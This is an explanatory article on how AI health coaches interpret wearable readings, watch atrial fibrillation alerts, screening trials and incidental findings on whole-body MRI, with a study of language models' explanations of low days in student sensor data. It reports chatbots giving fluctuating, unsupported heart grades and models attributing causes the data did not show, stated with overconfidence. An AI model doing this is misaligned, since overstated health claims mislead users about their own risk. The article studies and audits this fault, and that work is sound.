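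OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the wide swings. It suggested that ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently in each conversation, and said it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbots' outputs inherently vary. Both companies said their products don't provide clinical assessments, yet both products gave a man a grade for his heart. No one has shown what such a grade predicts. Both products could have declined to give one, as they did when asked to estimate the age at which he would die.

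When asked to look more deeply, Fowler's doctor ordered a repeat blood fat test that included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease. Neither product suggested this, so the same analysis that raised a false alarm also left out a useful test.

This was one man's test of an early version, and the fluctuating grades may well be rarer now. Fowler also liked ChatGPT's charts and its answers to narrow questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children. His step counts were enough to answer that question but not to grade his heart health.

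The strength of the evidence for wearable measurements varies greatly. Tudor and colleagues put step counts, resting heart rate and the detection of atrial fibrillation (the rhythm disorder that user B's watch looks for) in the best-supported group. Studies link all three to health outcomes, and there is at least some evidence that using them helps. Low heart-rate variability also predicts worse outcomes, but manufacturers don't measure it in a standard way. For blood pressure without a cuff, oxygen readings below 90% and "age" scores calculated from the pulse, researchers have mostly tested whether the device measures or predicts something, not whether anyone benefits. If a coach combines all of these into one score, the weaker measurements make that score less reliable than the best-supported measurements alone.

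### Explanations that go beyond the data

Coaches also explain why someone slept poorly, moved less or felt low on a particular day. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such explanations show epistemic overreach, meaning they imply more than the data can justify. The engineer who asked Claude which colleague was stressing him got an answer of this kind.

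The researchers took 829 days from three long-running studies of US college students (StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience) when a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's own recent average. If daily values are normally distributed, about one day in six is that low, so ordinary variation could account for many of these days.

Each of three small language models explained each day six times, once for every combination of three amounts of data and two prompts, for a total of 14,922 explanations. The smallest amount of data covered only activity, sleep and mood. The second added signals such as phone use and conversations, and the third also added context such as location, term dates or deadlines. The open prompt asked what might have caused the drop. The bounded prompt told the model to keep to the listed evidence, acknowledge what was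 missing, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty.

A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked every explanation against 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it named a cause that the data didn't support. The score is the share of questions answered yes, so 0 is best, and an average of 0.15 means a little over two kinds of overreach per explanation. The table gives the average score with the open prompt, then with the bounded one.

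| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

Unsupported causes were the most common fault. With the open prompt, the judge answered yes to 30% to 39% of the questions about causes, depending on the dataset. The figure was 23% to 26% for overconfidence and 17% to 22% for unsupported conclusions about the student's health or state of mind. The models almost never got the order of events wrong. A typical bad explanation described the low day correctly but attributed it to stress or fatigue that nobody had measured.

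More data didn't reliably help. In StudentLife, the open-prompt score was 0.170 with the least data and 0.168 with the most. It fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience, but those declines came from Llama and Qwen. GPT-5-nano's score rose slightly in all three datasets. Zhu and colleagues think that context gives a model more facts to cite, but also more material for a story. A deadline on Thursday makes "academic stress" a tempting explanation for a bad night on Wednesday, though the calendar shows only that there was a deadline. This is a problem for coaches marketed on letting users connect all their data.

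The bounded prompt, which added only a few sentences of instruction, cut the overall scores by 37% to 42%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5-nano, which had overreached the most. Qwen barely improved, and Llama got slightly worse in a few conditions where it had hardly overreached to begin with. The prompt was better at removing claims about causes and diagnoses than at making the tone less confident. Hedging can also hide overreach, as in "this could reflect fatigue" when nothing in the data suggests fatigue.

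The scores are rough. When two of the researchers checked 100 explanations by hand, they agreed only 75% of the time on whether an explanation overreached at all. The three models are also much weaker than those behind today's coaches, so the audit can't show how often ChatGPT or Claude makes this mistake. It is still a good reason to check for it, and the audit's 16 questions could form part of a release test.

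### How a watch detects an irregular pulse

User B's watch has reported an irregular pulse, which could mean atrial fibrillation. In this disorder, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating. Blood can then pool and clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. The disorder often comes and goes, and many people with it have no symptoms.

The watch shines light into the skin and times the pulses of blood. This shows that the beats are irregular but not why. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity and can show whether the small wave that normally precedes each beat is missing. An optical sensor can't detect that wave. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation* that the sensor therefore struggles to tell atrial fibrillation from premature beats, which are common and often harmless.

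The watch also checks the pulse only now and then. Apple's original algorithm analysed one minute of pulse every two hours, switched to every 15 minutes after an irregular reading, and sent an alert when five out of six readings were irregular. Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025), in *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, calculate that an unbroken episode would have to last about an hour and a quarter to trigger an alert. Apple hasn't published the details of later versions. Fitbit's algorithm required at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*. An "irregular pulse" alert can therefore mean different things on different devices.

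### How often an alert is right

The chance that B's alert is correct depends on how common atrial fibrillation is among people like him. Suppose 100,000 people wear a hypothetical watch with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Per 100,000 wearers | If 0.5% have the disorder | If 5% have it |
|---|---|---|
| People with atrial fibrillation | 500 | 5,000 |
| True alerts | 450 | 4,500 |
| False alerts | 995 | 950 |
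| Share of alerts that are correct | 31% | 83% |
| People the watch misses | 50 | 500 |

The 0.5% column fits a young group, and the 5% column fits an old one. Even 0.5% is probably too high for a 35-year-old man, since a large Californian study in 2001 found diagnosed atrial fibrillation in only 0.1% of adults under 55. At that rate, the same watch would give 90 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only 8% of its alerts would be correct.

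The share of alerts that are correct depends just as much on the specificity. If it were 99.8% instead of 99%, the 0.5% column would have 199 false alerts instead of 995, and 69% of alerts would be correct instead of 31%. So a coach can tell B that an alert at his age is less trustworthy than the same alert at 75, but it has no basis for telling him that his alert is 31% likely to be right.

The Apple Heart Study, published in 2019, enrolled 419,297 people with an average age of 41 and monitored them for a median of 117 days. The watch alerted 2,161 of them, or 0.52%. Because that figure includes both true and false alerts, the specificity over that period must have been above 99%. The researchers sent the alerted people an ECG patch to wear for up to a week, and 450 returned one with usable data.

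Of those 450, 153 (34%) had atrial fibrillation on the patch. The study's better-known figure, a positive predictive value of 0.84, covers only people who got another alert while wearing the patch. In 84% of those cases, the patch showed atrial fibrillation at the time of the alert. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, a review, overstates this result by taking it to mean that 84% of notifications accurately reflected the disorder. People who get a second alert are much more likely to have the disorder than someone like B, who is looking at his first.

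Some of the other 66% may also have had atrial fibrillation when they were alerted. The *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* suggests that early atrial fibrillation may have come and gone, so someone could have had it on the day of the alert and a normal rhythm throughout the week of the patch. The accuracy of a first alert therefore probably lies between 34% and 84%. Even that range is a guess, because only about one in five of the alerted people returned a usable patch, and they may differ from the rest.

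Among people aged 65 or over, the patch found atrial fibrillation in 35%, almost the same share as overall. This is much lower than the table would suggest, possibly because premature beats are also more common in older people, so false alerts increase with age as well as true ones. The Fitbit Heart Study, with 455,699 people, showed the same gap. The predictive value for simultaneous readings was 98%, but only about a third of the returned patches showed atrial fibrillation.

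In 2020, Mayo Clinic doctors reported on 264 patients whose clinic records mentioned an abnormal pulse reading from an Apple Watch. Some had received an alert, while others had noticed an odd number themselves. About 60% had a standard ECG. Only 30 patients (11%) received a heart diagnosis that called for action, including six of the 41 (15%) whose records described an explicit alert. These percentages are lower than the Apple study's 34% partly because the doctors counted a different outcome, and some of the patients already knew they had atrial fibrillation.

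Many people seek care after an alert. AJMC's *Giant Study Suggests Apple Watch Accurately Catches AFib* reports that 57% of those alerted in the Apple study said in a follow-up survey that they had contacted a clinician. Johnson and colleagues estimate that if every alerted smartwatch owner in the world wore an ECG patch for a week, the patches would produce 31 million days of recordings. They doubt that this is a good use of scarce monitoring when many stroke patients, who need it more, get too little. A week's monitoring detects atrial fibrillation in a third of alerted wearers, compared with only 9% to 10% of patients in general, but Johnson and colleagues argue that a diagnosis matters less in people whose risk of stroke is low.

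A lack of alerts shouldn't reassure users, either. In the Fitbit study, only 68% of the people whose patch showed atrial fibrillation had an alert at the time. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) reports on a more recent trial of two smartwatches in people who had just had a stroke. Detection depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long people wore the watch. If a coach tells a stroke survivor "no irregular rhythms this month," it may be because they didn't wear the watch.

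### Whether finding more atrial fibrillation prevents strokes

*Precision prevention and the temporal disruption of evidence* (Green, Haase and Spalletta, 2025) quotes Apple's website as saying that "early diagnosis and treatment can prevent" complications such as stroke. That is a claim about clinical utility, and researchers have tested it with a device far more sensitive than a watch.

The LOOP trial enrolled 6,004 Danes aged 70 to 90 who had no known atrial fibrillation but had high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure or an earlier stroke. A quarter received an implanted recorder that monitored the heart continuously, and the rest had usual care. Doctors offered anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots, to anyone in the recorder group who had an episode of atrial fibrillation lasting six minutes or more, according to *The ABC‐Stroke Risk Score and Effects of Atrial Fibrillation Screening*.

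After more than five years, doctors had diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 31.8% of the recorder group and 12.2% of the usual-care group. Anticoagulant use was also higher with the recorder, at 29.7% against 13.1%. But 4.5% of the recorder group had a stroke or a similar blockage elsewhere in the body, against 5.6% with usual care, and chance could explain the difference, because the result is compatible with anything from a 39% reduction in risk to a 5% increase. Major bleeding was slightly more common with the recorder, at 4.3% against 3.5%, which could also be chance.

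LOOP therefore shows that screening can lead to well over twice as many diagnoses without a nearly proportional fall in strokes, even in people at high risk. It doesn't prove that screening is useless, but some of the extra diagnoses look like overdiagnosis. A later analysis of the trial, *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, suggests one reason strokes didn't fall further. Relatively few of them came from clots formed in the heart, the kind that treating atrial fibrillation prevents. Disabling and fatal strokes didn't fall significantly either.

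Less thorough screening did slightly better in the Swedish STROKESTOP trial, described in *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (Svennberg and Braunschweig, 2021). Researchers randomly assigned 28,768 people aged 75 or 76 to be invited for screening or not. Those who came recorded a handheld ECG twice a day for two weeks. Only 51% of those invited took part, yet the invited group had 4% fewer strokes, other clots, serious bleeds and deaths combined, a small benefit that only just reached statistical significance. Brief spot checks mostly catch atrial fibrillation that is present much of the time, while an implant also finds a few minutes of it in three years. If the longer episodes carry most of the risk, a more sensitive detector mainly adds diagnoses that matter less.

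Two trials tested anticoagulants in people whose pacemakers or other implants had detected short episodes of atrial fibrillation. In NOAH-AFNET 6, with 2,536 patients, edoxaban didn't significantly reduce the combined rate of strokes, other clots and cardiovascular deaths, and it increased the combined rate of deaths and major bleeds from 4.5 to 5.9 per 100 patients a year. In ARTESiA, with 4,012 patients, apixaban lowered the yearly rate of strokes and similar clots from 1.24% to 0.78% compared with aspirin, but raised the rate of major bleeding from 0.94% to 1.71%. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, apixaban prevented about five strokes or similar clots and caused about eight major bleeds. Many people would accept that trade-off, because a stroke often does more lasting damage than a bleed.

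The two trials conflict less than they appear to. A pooled analysis found that the drugs cut strokes caused by clots by about a third and raised major bleeding by about 60%. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the person's initial stroke risk. In ARTESiA, apixaban prevented about 1.3 strokes or similar clots per 100 patients a year among those with the highest risk scores, but about 0.1 among those with the lowest. The patients in both trials were in their late seventies on average, and implanted devices, not watches, had detected their episodes.

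Trials of smartwatches have so far shown mainly that they detect more atrial fibrillation. In the Dutch EQUAL trial of 437 people aged 65 or over at raised risk of stroke, doctors diagnosed the condition in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the others, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Smartwatch Screening Detects More Atrial Fibrillation*. Of the 21 people diagnosed in the watch group, 12 had no symptoms. The American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026) reports major cardiac events in 0.9% of each group, or about two people in each, which is far too few to reveal a benefit or a harm.

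EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, a commentary for doctors on EQUAL, argues that early detection isn't overdiagnosis when earlier treatment meaningfully reduces risk. That is a fair point for EQUAL's participants, many of whom would qualify for anticoagulants once diagnosed. But the argument depends on treatment helping people whose episodes only a watch would have found, and that still needs testing. Johnson and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that no prospective data showed an effect of treating these people.

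Larger trials could settle whether detecting more atrial fibrillation (AF) improves outcomes. Heartline enrolled more than 34,000 Americans aged 65 or over and assigned three quarters of them to an Apple Watch programme. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* said Heartline's results were due at a conference at the end of March 2026. In October, *From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026) still found only limited evidence that better detection with wearable and portable ECGs leads to better outcomes. SAFER, a British trial, uses a handheld ECG for three weeks. The University of Cambridge reports that more than 23,000 people completed the screening, which found over 800 cases, and that more than 80% of those diagnosed started anticoagulants. SAFER's figures for strokes and other serious events are due in 2028.

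Watch makers haven't waited for these trials, so their alerts reach millions of people before researchers know whether they help. A national screening programme has to show a benefit before it starts. One of the 43 Danish family doctors interviewed by Green and colleagues called the alerts "unauthorized screening". An AI coach that interprets the alerts becomes part of this unproven screening.

### What user B's alert means

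A coach that warns B about strokes because of his alert is assuming that the alert is right, that his stroke risk is high enough to treat, and that treatment helps people whose atrial fibrillation a watch detected. The alert may well be wrong. Doctors usually recommend anticoagulants once the estimated risk of stroke reaches about 2% a year, according to EBSCO. They estimate this risk with a score based on age, high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure, previous strokes and arterial disease. A healthy man of 35 scores zero. Even if an ECG confirmed atrial fibrillation, B would probably not need anticoagulants, and nobody has tested them in people like him.

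B may be able to learn more from the watch itself, since many models can record a 30-second ECG. El-Medany and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 94% for the software that reads these recordings. If the chance that B has atrial fibrillation were 31%, as in the illustrative table, a positive recording would raise it to about 87% and a negative one would lower it to about 6%. A negative recording lowers the chance that much only if B makes it while his pulse is still irregular, because a normal recording the next morning is weak evidence about the night before.

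A coach shouldn't dismiss the alert either. Atrial fibrillation at 35 is unusual enough that doctors look for a cause, such as an overactive thyroid, heavy drinking, sleep apnoea or an inherited heart condition, and some of these need treatment whatever B's stroke risk is. All the percentages above describe people who feel well, so they don't apply to B if he has fainted or has chest pain or trouble breathing.

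## Reading an incidental finding on a scan

Unlike user B's alert, which may be false, the 8 mm nodule in user C's thyroid is almost certainly there. Her coach has to work out whether it matters from a few lines that a radiologist probably wrote for another doctor.

### How scan reports reach a coach

Companies now sell whole-body MRI scans directly to healthy people. The scan takes about an hour and uses no radiation. Prenuvo, the market leader, charges $2,499, and SimonMed's prices start at about $1,299, according to MedCity News' *Researchers Say Whole-Body MRI Companies Are Inflating the Scans’ Medical Benefits* (2026). Function Health, which owns a third seller, Ezra, already lets users connect their lab results to ChatGPT and Claude. Schwitzer reports in *Magnetic lure of MRI scans* (2026) that researchers who analysed 11 Australian websites promoting the scans counted 188 statements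 of benefit and only 14 of harm.

People can also buy a more targeted scan, the coronary calcium CT, which measures hardened plaque in the heart's arteries. Since 2018, US cholesterol guidelines have suggested it for some middle-aged people who are undecided about taking a statin, and a score of zero is often a reason to wait before starting one. But the images also show part of the lungs, so the scan may reveal a lung nodule.

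Other reports come from scans that doctors ordered for another reason. US rules that took effect in 2021 require hospitals and clinics to release most results without delay, so patients often read them before their doctors do. *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* (Kierans, Hentel and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman whose whole-body MRI report appeared online at 8:30 p.m. It mentioned a "splenic artery aneurysm", a bulge in the artery that supplies the spleen. She searched the term, concluded that she had a 10% chance of imminent rupture and death, and drove to an emergency department. Her appointment to discuss the scan was at least a day away, and she had no number to call. Someone in her position today might well ask an AI health coach.

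Patients are sometimes told too little about an incidental finding. In *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department*, Nasta, Morelli and colleagues (2026) found 53 suspected tumours among 35,081 visits to an Italian emergency department. Some probably explained the patient's symptoms, so not all were incidental. Doctors sent 72% of these patients straight home, and most discharge summaries contained no follow-up plan. A coach that noticed a forgotten lung lesion in an old report could help the patient a great deal.

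### What 1,000 whole-body scans find

Neczypor writes that up to 32% of whole-body MRI scans in people without symptoms show incidental findings, and that fewer than 2% detect a tumour. The 32% matches a 2019 review by Kwee and Kwee, which pooled 12 studies of more than 5,000 people. In that review, 32% is the average rather than an upper limit, and it covers only findings that were critical or of unclear importance. Results varied widely between studies, partly because some added scans of the heart or colon, so the confidence interval ran from 18% to 50%.

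The tumour figure is better supported. Hall (2025) reports in *New Meta-Analysis Says Whole-Body MRI ‘Lacks Significant Diagnostic Yield’* that a 2025 meta-analysis of 10 studies with 9,024 participants found confirmed cancer in 1.57%.

So of 1,000 people scanned, about 320 will have a finding that a doctor may want to investigate, and fewer than 20 will have a tumour. At least 300 will have a finding that isn't a tumour, such as a harmless lump or another disease. The table adds figures from Hall and from CFPCLearn's *Whole-Body MRI for Cancer Screening*, a summary for Canadian family doctors.

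| Per 1,000 people scanned | Number |
|---|---|
| Any abnormality | About 940 |
| A finding that needs further investigation | 120 to 320, depending on the review |
| A biopsy | 20 to 220, depending on the study |
| Confirmed cancer | 11 to 16 |
| Deaths prevented | Unknown |

The ranges are wide partly because radiologists use different thresholds for what to count. *Real-World Evidence from 80,000+ Whole-Body MRIs* (Datta, Chodakiewitz and colleagues, 2026) covers 81,786 Prenuvo customers. Prenuvo's radiologists reported a possibly relevant finding in 61% of them, mostly something to discuss with a doctor, but judged that only about 5% needed a prompt diagnostic work-up. A company that quotes 5% and a critic who quotes 30% may therefore be describing similar scans. The thyroid was the third most common site of these findings, after the spine and liver, and nearly all the thyroid findings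 were nodules, so User C's result is ordinary.

### From findings to outcomes

In May 2026 JAMA published *Elective MRI Screening of the General Public—Buyer Beware*, an editorial by radiologists Matthew Davenport and Scott Reeder. They think the scans are more likely to lead to harmful procedures than to save lives. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician and researcher at Brown University, told MedCity News that he also suspects the scans do more harm than good, but he did not call this established.

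Of the 16 or so people per 1,000 whose scan finds cancer, some may live longer because it was found. Others will be overdiagnosed, have a cancer that doctors could have treated just as well after symptoms appeared, or have one that has already spread too far. Nobody knows how many of the 16 belong in each group.

Early detection doesn't always save lives, even with a deadly cancer. In Page's *Doctors urge caution regarding elective MRI scans*, Davenport cites an ovarian cancer screening trial in which 212 women in the screened group received a diagnosis and more than 1,000 had unnecessary surgery, but screening didn't reduce deaths.

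No randomised trial has compared people who have whole-body MRI with people who don't. The best prospective evidence comes from SHIP, a study of the general population in north-eastern Germany. In *The effects of incidental findings from whole-body MRI*, Richter, Sierocinski and colleagues (2020) followed 3,371 participants who had the scan between 2008 and 2012. The SHIP team told 1,022 of them (30%) about a finding, usually a possible tumour. Richter and colleagues counted biopsies in the two years before and after the study visit.

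Among those 1,022 people, biopsies that found no tumour rose from 97 to 169, and biopsies that found cancer rose from 18 to 40. Among the 5,731 participants who weren't told of an MRI finding, most of whom hadn't been scanned, biopsies that found no tumour rose by 18% and those that found cancer rose by 58%. Subtracting those background rises leaves roughly 55 extra biopsies that found no tumour and 12 that found cancer, or between four and five without a tumour for each cancer. This estimate is rough because scans weren't assigned at random and the records missed some biopsies sent to private laboratories. The researchers had no data on whether the earlier diagnoses prevented any deaths.

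### The companies' best case

Prenuvo's doctors argue that whole-body MRI finds cancer at a respectable rate. Their paper, *Clarifying interpretation of cancer detection utility from whole-body MRI* (Chodakiewitz, Durand and Exuzides, 2025), compares its detection rate of 1.6% to 2.2% with 0.4% to 0.5% for a mammogram and about 1% for lung CT in heavy smokers. But a first scan of many organs should find more cancers than a scan of one, because it picks up tumours that have accumulated over years. Doctors also recommend mammograms and lung CT because trials showed fewer deaths, not because of how many cancers they find. South Korea's thyroid scans found many cancers without reducing deaths.

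The 2.2% comes from a study of 1,011 Prenuvo customers. *Noncontrast screening whole body MRI with diffusion-weighted imaging for multi cancer detection* (Westgate, Nayeri and colleagues, 2025) followed them for about 14 months. The scans found 22 cancers, 14 of which appeared not to have spread. About half of the purely diagnostic biopsies found cancer, which suggests that customers had few pointless biopsies. But 18% had booked the scan because of specific symptoms, so the yield in people who feel well may be lower. The researchers collected outcomes by phone and had little information on the extra scans and appointments that came before a biopsy.

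Prenuvo's *Clinical mission* also advertises a "negative predictive value" of 99.8%, meaning that almost nobody who went without a biopsy was diagnosed with cancer in the following year. That number sounds better than it is because few people are diagnosed with cancer in any one year. The study counted 24 cancers, including two that the scans missed. Telling all 1,011 customers that they were clear would have been right for 97.6% of them.

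The companies' strongest argument concerns diseases other than cancer. In *Evaluating Whole-Body MRI Screening on Its Own Merits*, Patel, Brook and Durand (2026) answer the JAMA editorial by pointing to fatty liver, aneurysms and fibroids, which are common and often go undiagnosed. They are right that a real aneurysm isn't a false positive. But each condition needs its own evidence that finding it early helps. Trials do support using a cheap ultrasound to look for abdominal aortic aneurysms in older men. Fibroids without symptoms rarely need treatment. Most people with a fatty liver will be told to lose weight and drink less, and they can get that advice without a $2,499 scan.

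Daniel Durand, Prenuvo's chief medical officer, asked MedCity News whether people would have mammography today if critics had attacked it in the 1980s or 1990s as they now attack whole-body MRI. But by the mid-1980s, randomised trials had already shown that mammography reduced deaths from breast cancer. Otis Brawley, an oncologist at Johns Hopkins, estimates that an equivalent trial of whole-body MRI would need 50,000 to 150,000 people and take 10 to 30 years. Small companies may be unable to pay for that, and companies whose scans already sell have little reason to. Prenuvo's Hercules study aims to follow up to 10,000 people for a decade, but it is observational.

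About 14 months after their scans, some Hercules participants said the benefits outweighed the worry (Imaging Technology News, *Whole-Body MRI Study Participants Say Benefits Outweigh Worry*, 2026). This matters because worry is one of the harms that critics raise. But it can't settle the argument about overdiagnosis, since overdiagnosed patients are often grateful too.

Kierans and colleagues, whose hospital sells the scans, offer a more favourable calculation. They estimate that at $1,000 a scan plus $300 for follow-up, screening would be good value if about 3.3 people per 1,000 each gained 3.83 years of healthy life from early detection. Studies find 11 to 22 cancers per 1,000 people, so between 15% and 30% of those patients would need to benefit that much. That is conceivable, but the 3.83-year figure comes from research on cancer blood tests, and Kierans and colleagues think it is probably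 too high for MRI.

### People at high inherited risk

Whole-body MRI can be justified for people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, an inherited fault in a gene that normally suppresses tumours. Guidelines recommend regular scans for them because most develop cancer, often young and in almost any organ, and doctors try to spare them radiation.

In *Evaluation of whole-body MRI for cancer early detection in Li-Fraumeni syndrome*, 75 people had 325 scans, which found cancer in nine people (12%). Of the 23 scans that looked suspicious for cancer, nine turned out to show it. Another 89 scans showed benign findings that needed review, or about ten for each cancer, even in this high-risk group. Among people at ordinary risk, the figures above give about 19 findings that aren't cancer for each one that is.

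One observational study found five-year survival of 88.8% in people with the syndrome who had surveillance and 59.6% in those who didn't, according to *Applying ONCO-RADS to whole-body MRI cancer screening in a retrospective cohort*. Lead-time and length bias probably account for part of that gap. The patients' extreme risk and the lack of other tests for many of their cancers are equally important reasons for scanning. A coach should therefore ask about family history before repeating the general advice against these scans. Several relatives with cancer at a young age would be a reason to suggest genetic counselling.

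### How guidelines sort findings

Radiologists have rules for deciding which findings to leave alone. The American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes white papers on incidental findings in different organs, and the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, covers lung nodules seen on CT. Both sort findings by size, appearance and the patient's risk. The table simplifies four sets of rules, including the Bosniak system for kidney cysts.

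| Finding | Size | Appearance | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solid lung nodule | Under 6 mm: usually no follow-up. 6 to 8 mm: CT in 6 to 12 months. Over 8 mm: consider CT at 3 months, PET or biopsy | Hazy nodules have a separate schedule | Smoking and other risks can justify a CT at 12 months even under 6 mm |
| Adrenal nodule | Under 1 cm: usually no follow-up. Over 4 cm: consider surgery | Low density on CT points to a harmless, fatty lump | Past cancer or signs of excess hormones call for more tests |
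| Kidney cyst | Matters less than appearance | Thin walls: ignore. Thick walls or solid parts: MRI with contrast dye | Age and other illnesses affect treatment |
| Thyroid nodule | Ultrasound from 10 mm under age 35, or from 15 mm at 35 and over | Abnormal lymph nodes or spread beyond the thyroid: ultrasound at any size | Serious illness can make follow-up pointless |

These rules rest mostly on observational studies and expert agreement, and many don't fit a screening MRI well. *Significant Pulmonary and Mediastinal Findings in Patient Driven MRI Whole Body Screening* (Fong, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,434 lung lesions in 118,019 Prenuvo scans, with a median size of 7 mm. About 31% were under 6 mm, small enough that a low-risk person would usually need no follow-up under the Fleischner thresholds. But those thresholds assume a CT, which shows the lungs much better than MRI does.

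Most screening scans also leave out the contrast dye that helps radiologists identify a lump. Kierans and colleagues describe a 54-year-old whose scan showed a 4.2 cm mass, possibly in the stomach. An MRI with contrast a week later showed that it was a harmless tangle of blood vessels on the liver. A 38-year-old with a suspected stomach tumour needed a CT, an endoscopy and a biopsy before doctors learned that it was misplaced pancreatic tissue.

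### User C's 8 mm nodule

The ACR's 2015 white paper covers thyroid nodules that turn up on a CT or MRI. A coach can apply it to user C in four steps.

1. *Do the criteria cover her?* They are for adults without symptoms or a special risk of thyroid cancer. C feels well, but the coach needs to ask about her family history and past radiation to her neck.
2. *Does the scan show warning signs?* Abnormal lymph nodes or growth into nearby tissue would call for an ultrasound at any size. Suppose that her report rules out both.
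3. *Does she have a serious illness that limits her life expectancy?* If so, doctors would usually leave the nodule alone. She doesn't.
4. *Is the nodule large enough for her age?* At 45, her threshold for an ultrasound is 15 mm, and the nodule measures 8 mm.

The criteria therefore call for no further tests. The exact measurement hardly matters. Kierans and colleagues image the neck in slices 5 mm thick, so a measurement of 8 mm could easily be off by 1 or 2 mm, but an error of 7 mm is unlikely.

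An ultrasound would probably not change her treatment either. Under the ACR's separate scoring system for thyroid ultrasound, even the most suspicious-looking nodules don't qualify for a biopsy until they reach 10 mm. If hers looked highly suspicious, she would get repeat ultrasounds, possibly for years.

C's nodule could still be cancer. Doctors at Kuma Hospital in Japan monitored 1,235 people with thyroid cancers of 10 mm or less instead of operating straight away. Over ten years, about 8% of the tumours grew noticeably and about 4% spread to lymph nodes, but nobody died of thyroid cancer. Because the hospital kept monitoring these patients, the result doesn't prove that ignoring a nodule is equally safe, but it does show that C's situation isn't an emergency.

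Her report may recommend an ultrasound anyway. Kierans and colleagues' table of recommendations lists "Thyroid US" for a thyroid nodule and gives no minimum size. If C's report recommends one too, her coach shouldn't simply overrule it. The radiologist may have seen something worrying or be following a blanket policy, and C can ask which.

Several details would change the answer:

- a lump she can feel, a hoarse voice or trouble swallowing
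- radiation to her head or neck in childhood
- close relatives with thyroid cancer, or an inherited syndrome that causes it
- abnormal lymph nodes, or growth beyond the thyroid
- a bright spot in the thyroid on a PET scan
- clear growth since an earlier scan.

### What the report leaves out

A coach that has only a report can't see the images, and it may not have the full report. Weill Cornell, where Kierans works, uses a language model to write plain-language versions of reports, which a nurse practitioner and a radiologist check. These versions are easier to read, but they may omit details that the guidelines depend on. Before classifying a finding, a coach should ask for the original report's exact wording, including the size, the description, the lines about nearby lymph nodes and any recommendation.

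A coach can't judge the risk of a finding from its name alone. The woman who drove to the emergency department had a splenic artery aneurysm, and so did a customer on Prenuvo's website who believes the scan may have saved her life. US vascular surgeons generally recommend treating these aneurysms once they reach 3 cm, but at any size in women who could become pregnant, because a rupture in pregnancy is so dangerous. A coach would have to ask how large the aneurysm is and whether the woman could become pregnant before reassuring or warning either of them.

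Earlier scans matter most when the report describes a finding as new or uncertain. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,000 abdominal scan reports in which 4.1% of the recommendations for more tests were avoidable because an earlier scan already contained the needed information. Nearly a third of those earlier scans covered a different part of the body. User C may not think to mention an old chest CT, but it could have included the lower part of her thyroid. If it shows that the nodule was the same size five years ago, she has much less to worry about.

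A summary that omits part of a report can also make a finding seem safer than it is. In another of Kierans and colleagues' cases, the radiologist described a 2.1 cm kidney lesion as either a cyst that had bled or a solid mass, and recommended an MRI with contrast. The patient put off the MRI. A year later the lesion measured 3.6 cm, and surgeons removed a kidney cancer. A coach working from a summary that said only "possible cyst" could easily have encouraged the delay.

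## Choosing the next step

After interpreting a result, a coach has to suggest what to do about it. The user can do nothing, repeat the measurement, watch for particular changes, book a routine appointment or seek urgent care. A coach can over-triage, advising more urgent care than the case needs, or under-triage, advising less.

### Danger signs come first

Before explaining a result, a coach should ask about symptoms that need emergency care whatever the blood test or watch shows. These include chest pain, fainting, trouble breathing, weakness on one side, slurred speech and sudden confusion. A watch ECG can't detect a heart attack, so someone with chest pain and a normal recording still needs an ambulance.

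Some results signal danger even when the person feels well. A very high potassium level, for example, can stop the heart with little warning. Labs usually call someone about these results, but a coach reading an uploaded report can't assume the user was told.

A danger sign also lowers how sure anyone needs to be before acting. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a South African study in which clinicians judged invented cases of possible tuberculosis in people with HIV. Their choices implied that they would start treatment at a tuberculosis probability of about 80% for a stable hospital patient, but at 3.4% for an unstable one. The probability at which a test became worthwhile also fell, from 8.2% to 0.08%. A coach that calculates the probability of a disease before asking how the person feels may therefore compare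 it with the wrong threshold.

The coach's questions should fit the result. It should ask User B about fainting and chest pain. User A, whose TSH is 4.8, doesn't need a list of stroke symptoms, which could convince him that his thyroid result is an emergency.

### The five steps

| Next step | When it fits | What the coach should add |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Normal variation explains the result, or no further answer would change what anyone does | What new information would reopen the question |
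| Repeat the measurement | The result is borderline or surprising, or the conditions were poor | When to repeat it, how to prepare, and what each outcome would mean |
| Watch for named changes | The finding is probably harmless but could grow or cause symptoms | Which changes matter, and what to do if one appears |
| Book routine care | The person needs an examination, a prescription or a test they can't arrange alone | The reason, the time frame and the question to ask |
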